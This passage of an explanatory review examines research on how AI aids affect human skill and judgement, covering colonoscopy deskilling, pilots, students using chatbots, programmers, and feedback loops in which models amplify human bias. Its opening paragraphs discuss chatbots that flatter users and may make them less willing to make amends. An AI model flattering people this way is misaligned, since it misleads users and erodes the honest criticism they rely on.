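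Even then, she might simply believe that she does less harm than she used to think. Researchers could check this by measuring separately how much harm people think they have caused and whether they would make amends, similar to how Green and Chen studied risk scores. If the chatbot's users are less willing to make amends for harm they consider equally serious, they have come to care less about it.

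Researchers would have to measure conduct separately, preferably without relying on participants' self-reports. With everyone's consent, they could ask the friend or relative whether they ever received an apology. They would also have to record whom participants turned to for advice, because Cheng and colleagues suggest that repeated use of chatbots may displace human relationships. Someone who stops asking friends for advice could be affected by the loss of their criticism as well as by the chatbot's flattery, and the two problems would need different remedies. Researchers would also have to follow up the people who stopped using their chatbot. Since users prefer flattery, more people would probably abandon the critical version, and those who stayed might have been more willing to admit fault from the start.

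## Do experienced professionals lose skill when they work with recommendations?

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced doctors in Poland detected fewer precancerous growths when they worked without an AI aid than they had before the aid was introduced. Bainbridge predicted that operators who only monitor a machine would lose the skill to take over from it. It is less obvious why a doctor's skill should fade when she uses a decision aid, because she still examines the patient and makes the diagnosis.

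### How an aid could weaken a skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and watches a screen for growths such as polyps. The aid used at the Polish centres analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp. Using the aid could affect the doctor's skill in several steps.

Professionals who work with recommendations get less practice at searching alone. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) summarises accounts in which clinicians who hand over part of a task have fewer chances to repeat it and correct their mistakes. Some aids also reduce the number of cases people see. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the scan-reading workload by 44 percent.

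A doctor may search less carefully when she expects an AI aid to mark anything important. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had such an aid. They also cite a mammography study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers got worse at detection when they expected AI support.

She may also get less feedback on her own errors, because when the aid marks a polyp immediately, she never finds out whether she would have seen it herself. She could learn from her mistakes if the aid marked the polyps she overlooked only after she had examined that stretch of bowel.

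Finally, she becomes worse at noticing the aid's failures. When the aid misses a polyp, only her own search can find it. If she misses it too, the aid will seem more reliable than it is, which gives her even less reason to search.

A doctor might do worse without the aid because she has stopped looking carefully, even though she could still find the polyps if she tried. That would be a lapse of attention rather than deskilling. The two would look the same in a hospital's records, but a lapse should be much quicker to reverse.

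### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so hospitals use the measure to judge doctors. But nobody knows how many adenomas the patients have, so a fall in the rate could mean that doctors missed more of them or that there were fewer to find.

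Four centres introduced the aid between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the aid was on. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before and three months after the aid's introduction. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the aid. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

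Before the aid arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4 percent). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4 percent). The difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other measures changed less. In patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.9 in both periods. They also found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancerous, per 100 colonoscopies in each period. But these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

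### Other explanations for the fall

As with Kentucky's bail reform, other things changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the aid. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggests that busier doctors may have paid less attention to each examination. But the study did not count screening colonoscopies, which the extra diagnostic ones partly replaced, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

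The patients also changed. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas, but the median age fell from 62 to 59. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 percent of younger ones. For age alone to explain a fall of 6 points, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points (6 / 20.8). Given the two medians, the actual drop was probably much smaller. Other differences between the patients are harder to rule out because the records lacked a reason for the examination in more than a third of cases.

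Season may also have affected the comparison. Most of the earlier colonoscopies took place in autumn and most of the later ones in winter, and patients or staffing may have differed between the seasons.

The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, though the drop among the men could easily be due to chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why detection fell further at some centres than at others, but it would explain the overall fall only if detection had been unusually good across the centres in the first period.

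The results with the aid switched on are puzzling too. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about a fifth. If the Polish doctors and their patients had stayed the same, the detection rate with the aid should have been about 34 percent. It was 25.3 percent, slightly below the doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier, though that difference was not statistically significant. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the device may have worked less well in these centres, or the doctors may have become less attentive even with the aid on.

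Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors still did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without the aid, and people with decades of experience probably would not forget how to search in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on the aid makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. That would be a change in attention more than a loss of ability.

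### Later studies found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after they stopped. Six were experienced, having each performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doctors can record without waiting for a laboratory to identify the tissue. The table compares the experienced doctors with those in Poland. The two studies measured different things, so only the changes within each row are comparable.

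| Study | Before the aid | With the aid | Without it, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: at least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the experienced Norwegian doctors nor their less experienced colleagues showed a significant loss. Three of the six experienced doctors did better after the aid was gone and three did worse. But the study can't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

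The Polish doctors also alternated between days with and without the aid, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after doctors stop using the aid. This fits the idea that attention is the problem, because doctors who know they won't have the aid have a reason to search carefully again.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may have paid little attention to the aid. It did not help them find more polyps, and some of the study's doctors disliked its sound signal. If so, the experienced doctors never came to depend on the aid, and the study was a weak test of what happens to people who do.

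*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital where half of the endoscopy rooms had an aid, which is closer to the Polish arrangement. Detection without the aid did not decline. In unaided colonoscopies, doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

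However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the aid. The study can't rule this out because it had no group of doctors who never used the aid. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls the result reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the system. All the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced, so the editorial's claim that the fall there was greatest among less experienced doctors can't explain why the two studies disagree.

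Together, the colonoscopy studies give some reason to worry about doctors who switch between aided and unaided work, but little evidence of lasting loss of skill. Sánchez treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further research. Budzyń and two co-authors similarly described the study as a way to generate hypotheses in their reply to critics.

### Pilots and accountants

A few months with an aid may be too short to test for deskilling. Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised.

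The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without their usual aids, some had difficulty keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding which navigational step came next or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. This suggests that staying mentally involved may help preserve the skill, but it is only a correlation. The study also had no measurements from before the pilots began using automation, so it couldn't establish how much skill each pilot had lost.

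Evidence on manual flying is mixed. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had few problems handling the controls but lost track of where they were. A test of only the most visible part of a job might therefore miss a loss of skill.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues in which a group of accountants lost more skill. The accountants had used automated software, though not AI, continuously for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

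The accountants had used their software for years, not months like the Polish doctors, and it did the tasks for them, while the doctors kept doing colonoscopies with and without help. The accountants' case is therefore better evidence that people lose knowledge when they stop using it completely than that they lose it when they work with advice. After so many years, it can also be hard to tell whether accountants forgot the work or never learned it, because anyone who joined after the software arrived may never have done it by hand.

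The older cases fit Bainbridge's view that knowledge fades when people stop using it. The pilots retained their well-practised movements better than their grasp of what to do next, and the accountants forgot procedures. The Polish doctors' problem, if the aid caused it, was probably different, because they knew how to examine a bowel but may have become less vigilant.

### Worry is not a measurement

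Lenharo reports a 2026 survey in which 77 percent of US physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing skills. Their answers are evidence of how they feel about AI at work, but not evidence that anyone has become less skilled.

Similarly, people's reports that they practice less or find their work easier don't establish that they have lost skill. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said they rarely flew by hand, but they still did it reasonably well. A doctor who says that an aid makes her work easier may be describing the benefit the hospital wanted from it.

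### When is it acceptable to lose a skill?

Even when a study finds a loss of skill, the loss may not matter. Robert Wachter, a physician quoted by Rosenbluth, says the big question about the Polish finding is "so what?" Most doctors today could not examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, as doctors did in the eighteenth century, but few people would want them to spend years learning how.

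Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* about calculators, which freed mathematicians from routine arithmetic to work on harder problems. They expect doctors to spend less time on routine tasks and more on complex procedures, talking to patients and checking AI systems. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation in a letter about the Polish study. For example, a doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps might take more care to inspect every part of the bowel.

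This is a reasonable defence of giving up some skills, but the researchers in the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had gained anything in return. They had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were using the freed attention elsewhere. A doctor could also keep all her old diagnostic skills and still be unprepared for newer work because, as Germenis points out, medicine increasingly regroups patients by genes or predicted risk instead of traditional diagnoses.

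Whether a loss of skill is acceptable depends first on how the tool can fail. A calculator is almost never wrong, and a flat battery is obvious, but a polyp detector can miss a growth without any sign. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote an editorial on the Polish study, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from earlier tools because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train an algorithm at a particular time, and it may become less accurate as conditions change. A tool can also become unavailable while still working well, as the accountants discovered.

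If a decision aid fails, unaided skill matters more when someone has to take over immediately. A pilot has to keep flying without a working navigation system, whereas a clinic might be able to postpone routine colonoscopies for a day, which makes unaided skill less important as a backup. But postponing only helps if someone notices that the aid has failed.

Skill loss is hardest to deal with when people need the old skill to supervise the new tool. A doctor who uses an aid to find polyps, for example, may stop searching for them herself and get worse at it. She may still be able to check the spots that the aid marks, but to catch a polyp it has missed, she has to search the unmarked parts of the bowel.

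Deskilling seems more dangerous when a machine does most of a task and a person has to find what it missed than when the machine does the whole task. If a machine could reliably do the whole task, nobody would need the old skill. Oettl and colleagues argue the opposite, that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a machine can do a task completely by itself. But they also say that overseeing AI requires deep medical knowledge, so doctors can't safely exchange that knowledge for skill in oversight.

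Some simple arithmetic shows how much the takeover problem might matter in colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this gain is real and that doctors who use the aid do 6 points worse whenever it is off. If *f* is the share of colonoscopies without the aid, then

average change in detection = (1 − *f*) × 8.1 − *f* × 6

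If the aid is off for 10 percent of colonoscopies, detection still rises by 6.7 percentage points on average. The losses outweigh the gains only if the aid is off more than 57 percent of the time. So even if the aid caused the whole fall in detection in Poland, a hospital that almost always has it on could find more adenomas than before.

However, this holds only if the gain is measured against doctors whose skill the aid has not already weakened. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials overstate the benefit because the same doctors work both with and without the aid. If alternating makes their unaided work worse, their aided work looks better by comparison. In the Polish data, detection both with and without the aid was lower than before the aid was introduced, so no gain offset the loss.

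A fairer comparison would use doctors at other hospitals who don't have the aid. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration that compared 42 randomly selected facilities that had received detection devices with 97 control facilities. Detection rose with the devices for doctors of every skill level. This makes it more likely that the benefit is real, but it doesn't show how well those doctors would do if the devices were switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work or simulation without it.

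## Does assistance stop learners from acquiring skill?

Van de Sande and colleagues' advice to schedule regular work without AI can only preserve a skill that someone already has. A trainee who has used a decision aid since her first day may never acquire the skill. If she doesn't, her unaided results won't decline, because they were never good. To find out what she is missing, researchers have to compare her with trainees who learned without the aid.

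Suppose two trainees each start by reading 50 of 100 scans correctly. After a month, the one who practised alone reads 70 correctly. The one who practised with an aid reads 85 correctly with it and 60 without it. Her supervisor may think she is ahead, but her own skill has improved only half as much as her colleague's. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against treating such a gap between learners as a loss of skill, and recommends adding a group that doesn't practise. If people who had practised with the aid did worse than that group, there would be a stronger case that the aid had harmed them.

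Most of the experiments so far involve people learning mathematics or programming with a chatbot, not trainee doctors or caseworkers. In both situations, the learner can see an answer before working one out.

### A school trial with two chatbots

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues; journal version 2025) reports a randomised trial of GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, then students practised on exercises and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

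During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot that students could ask for the answer, and the rest had a tutor version of that chatbot. For each problem, the researchers gave the tutor version the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without giving the answer. The table shows the estimated average scores out of 100.

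| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent, or about 5 points. It helped the weakest students most during practice, but the gap between weak and strong students was no smaller in the exam. The tutor version largely removed the harm, though this estimate is uncertain by about 2.5 points. It more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better in the exam than students with a textbook.

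The students misjudged the effects of both tools, so a school could not have learned whether the tools helped by asking students. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

To explain the lower exam scores, Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and so never engaged with the material. It seems less likely that students learned the chatbot's mistakes, the way Vicente and Matute's participants picked up an AI's error. The chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers to the practice problems. But its logical errors, by far the more common kind, lowered practice scores without significantly lowering scores on the matching exam problems.

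That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't settle it. For problems that the chatbot always answered correctly, the estimated loss on the exam was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Unlike the ordinary chatbot, the tutor version had the correct solutions and withheld them, so the trial can't show which of these two safeguards mattered more.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't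 depend on their answers.

People who had used the assistant solved fewer of the last three problems than people who had worked alone (57 percent compared with 74 percent) and skipped more. However, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because they wanted to study only people who could do basic fractions. Someone who could not do fractions would fail this screening when working alone but pass it easily with the assistant. The screening and an attention check removed 26 percent of the comparison group and only 3 percent of the AI group. The exclusions therefore removed many of the weakest members of the comparison group but not of the AI group.

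Suppose the 43 people dropped from the comparison group would have solved one in ten of the final problems. Including them would lower that group's average to about 57 percent, the same as the AI group's.

In the second experiment, everyone first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based on those answers instead. This time they excluded about 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the comparison group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar showing worked solutions that the group had already seen, then removed the sidebar before the final problems so that both groups had something taken away.

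| Experiment | Solved alone: after AI → never had AI | Skipped: after AI → never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% → 74% | 20% → 11% |
| 2: fractions, fairer exclusions | 71% → 77% | 10% → 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% → 89% | 8% → 1% |

With the fairer exclusions, the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 to 6 percentage points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not significant. The second experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people did a little worse after having the assistant, but weak evidence that they gave up more easily. One of its three final problems had also appeared during practice, so people who had solved it themselves may simply have remembered it.

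The third experiment used reading questions in the style of a US college entrance test. Participants answered five questions comparing two short texts, either with or without the assistant, and then everyone answered three more without it. The two groups differed significantly in both correct answers and skipping. Skipping included any answer given in under five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts.

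Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. People who rarely struggle through a problem may also not find out what they can manage alone. Both explanations could hold even if participants forgot nothing. Some participants may just have been annoyed at losing the assistant, and they had nothing to gain from a correct answer.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and their choices seem to reflect differences between them. Those who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the comparison group, which had no assistant. Both groups worked without help, so lack of help can't explain the difference. The people who ignored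 the assistant were probably better at fractions or more motivated, though the three easy questions at the start did not detect this.

### Programmers learning a new tool

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. All of them had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half had been coding for at least seven years, so the experiment is as much about experienced programmers learning something new as about beginners.

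According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without the assistant averaged 67 percent. Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 of 27 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. A plausible reason is that people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. Programmers need to be able to find errors in order to check code that an AI has written.

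The AI group was not significantly faster overall, and some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
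|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as those without the assistant. But the 86 percent is the average of only two people, so it is weak evidence that asking for explanations helps people learn. Those two may have asked good questions because they already understood more, and the study can't rule this out because it randomised only who had the assistant. To test whether asking for explanations helps, researchers would have to randomly assign people to do it.

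In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway, some after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use. The same problem could affect any online experiment of this kind. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use other tools, but hidden use could still have distorted their comparisons in either direction.

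### Logic puzzles with help at a price

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how tempting the help was. Their 124 participants put six objects in order from a set of clues, first alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, and then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. One group had no help. Participants in the other two groups could give up points to learn the correct position of one object, 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

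All three groups improved. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order would fit the idea that help replaces practice, but the difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had received cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received none.

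Wu and colleagues put more emphasis on a comparison between groups that were not randomly assigned. The 49 people who asked for help later placed 3.42 objects per minute, while the 75 who did not ask placed 3.86. However, 33 of those 75 had access to help and chose not to use it. People who find puzzles easy have less reason to ask for help, so the difference may partly reflect how good people already were at the puzzles.

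The researchers then estimated each person's ability before and after, adjusting for starting ability. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests made no difference. This fits the pattern among the programmers and has the same weakness, because people who keep thinking before they ask may have learned fastest anyway.

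### Ten years of records from a mathematics platform

Experiments lasting an hour can't show whether students in general are learning less. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for signs of this in 3.2 million records from ALEKS, a commercial platform where students practise mathematics. They could not tell which students used AI, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot within seconds, with problems that require reading and moving a graph on the screen, which are much harder to give to a chatbot.

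Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In the platform's college placement tests, response times on word problems also fell, but only when students worked unsupervised. This pattern is hard to explain without AI use.

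The evidence that students also learned less is weaker. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems. If students had previously answered 60 percent correctly, they would now answer about 53 percent correctly. The estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2 to 44 percent.

In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use predicts both a fall in supervised tests and a rise in unsupervised ones. But even if AI use explains the rise, something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could have weakened students' grasp of word problems and caused the fall. The researchers also measured study time in one group of students and placement test results in another, so they cannot link a student's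 rushed homework to that student's wrong answers. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) examined the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, for a style of practice that suggests AI help: solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with a stronger tendency towards this style improved their ratings by about 6 percent less. This link was not clear among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one such contest, those who had moved further towards the style tended to score higher, though this result was just short of statistical significance.

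Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. But choosing easier problems could produce the same style of practice, and Yao could not observe AI use directly.

### Players who learned from programs

Some people have become better at making decisions with the help of machines. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that players of the board game Go made better decisions after programs appeared that could beat any human. Because the study compares play before and after, other changes in how players train may have contributed, but if strong programs simply made players lazy, one would expect their decisions to get worse. Yao describes a study of chess by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

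Competitive players have to choose their moves in a match without help. Afterwards, a player can review the game with a program and see where its choices differ from hers. She had a reason for each move, so she learns something about her own thinking from the comparison. A student who asks a chatbot for the answer before trying the problem has no attempt of her own to compare it with.

The comparison group in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned much as these players did. After a wrong answer, the correct solution appeared on the screen. People with the assistant could see the solution before trying, and they later did somewhat worse when working alone. The timing of the answer is a likely reason, but people who copied answers also did less arithmetic, so timing wasn't the only difference between the groups. Trattner proposes a trial that would better isolate the effect of timing. One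 group would see an AI's verdict on a claim immediately, while another would see the evidence and record a judgement before receiving the same verdict.

The kind of help matters too. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who received mathematics help that ChatGPT had written in advance improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for people who received no help. The result looks better than the Turkish one partly because the comparison group had less to work with than the Turkish students without AI, who had their books and notes.

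Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* reports a trial in Taipei in which students in a five-month Python course scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the exam when an algorithm matched the difficulty of each exercise to their progress. The two groups differed only in the order of their exercises. Both had the same AI tutor, according to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, so the trial shows that recommending what to practise can help people learn, but not whether students learn more with an AI tutor than without one.

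Some evidence also suggests that people can learn from recommendations at work. Yao cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on call-centre staff whose AI assistant sometimes went down. During these outages, staff who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, although by then they'd had more practice too. Trattner describes a dynamic decision-making task in which Karny and colleagues found that people did better with AI help and no worse once it was gone, but learned nothing detectable from it.

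### What an hour can show

The Turkish students took their exams in the same session as their practice. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Wu and colleagues also tested people within minutes of taking the help away. Some of the gap may therefore come from suddenly losing the help, and might fade once people get used to working alone.

The gap in skill between learners who had help and those who worked without it could also grow over time. Trattner points to research showing that practice that feels harder often leads to better results later, so an immediate test may understate the advantage of working without help. Skills also build on each other, so a small gap in one school year would become a larger one in the next. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that a student who never masters fractions will be unable to learn algebra.

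Longer studies exist, but most are not randomised. Trattner cites a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues on 26,811 Chinese secondary students tracked for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The estimates depend on the assumption that the scores of early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if struggling students turned to AI sooner.

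*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap between two kinds of evidence. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't measure what they learn. Current evidence therefore does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

The closest thing to a long randomised study of professionals is a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, which Yao summarises. The lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. On a later task without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not, but junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average. Their scores were more often either good or poor than those of juniors who had worked without AI. Autor and colleagues think that some juniors had learned faster with AI while others had let it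 do the work.

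## How do human and algorithmic faults make each other worse?

In most experiments on machine advice, researchers decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so what people do doesn't change its errors. In workplaces, developers often train models on people's past decisions, and people then pick up habits from the models. An error can therefore pass from people to a model and back, and may grow in the process.

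### From people to the model

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot report experiments with 1,401 participants in total. The main experiment follows a small error through several stages. 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, for half a second each, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again half of them more sad. The network classified 65 percent as more sad, a bias of 15 percentage points compared with 3 in the human answers.

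The network could do the task well. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers, it got 96 percent of new arrays right. To find out why it exaggerated people's bias, they also trained it on two artificial sets of answers with the same 3-point bias, one otherwise correct and the other otherwise random.

| Answers used for training | Accuracy of those answers | Their bias towards "more sad" | The network's bias |
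|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, slightly more of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, the answers are random, so the faces don't help to predict them. The network does best by always choosing "more sad", which matches 53 percent of the training answers. When the answers are nearly all correct, the faces predict them, and the network gains little from the small surplus of "more sad" answers. The participants' answers were inconsistent enough that the surplus helped the network predict them when the arrays were hard to read.

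*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example with photographs of female healthcare workers that don't show whether the women are doctors or nurses. Suppose the training labels call two-thirds of them nurses. A model that always picks the likelier label will call all of them nurses and be right 67 percent of the time. A model that assigns labels at random in the original proportions will keep the share at two-thirds but be right only about 56 percent of the time. A developer who selects for accuracy will therefore choose the more biased model.

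If the same thing happens in offices, a model will exaggerate a shared bias most where staff decide similar cases inconsistently. Managers may also want a model's help most in those cases.

### From the model to people

In the next stage of the faces experiment, 50 new people judged 150 arrays alone. Their slight initial bias faded with practice, and on average they called 49.9 percent of the arrays more sad. They then judged 300 more arrays, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own 33 percent of the time.

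Their first answers are more revealing because they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that array. The share of "more sad" answers rose to 56.3 percent on average and to 61.4 percent in the last block of trials. Their own judgments of new arrays had moved toward the network's, much as Vicente and Matute's participants adopted the error in the fake AI's labels.

Glickman and Sharot also ran a version of the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty people saw the first group's answers and then judged ten new arrays each. They called 54.8 percent of the arrays "more sad", which was not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people then saw these answers and did not become significantly more biased. Two further groups received false information about whose answers they were seeing.

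| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers told them | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's | An AI's | 33% | 6.4 points |
| The network's | A person's | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People's | An AI's | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People's | A person's | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People deferred about twice as often or more when they thought they were dealing with an AI, even if the answers really came from people. The bias they learned depended on both the answers and whether these were labelled as coming from an AI or a person. The label had a weaker effect on learning, which appeared only as a difference in how the bias developed over the blocks.

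The comparison doesn't show that people resist a biased person better than a biased machine. About 55 percent of the human answers were "more sad", compared with 65 percent of the network's, so participants in the human chain had much less bias to learn. A fairer test would have used human answers as biased as the network's. Glickman and Sharot suggest that consistency matters too, because people learn a pattern more easily from a source that applies it regularly.

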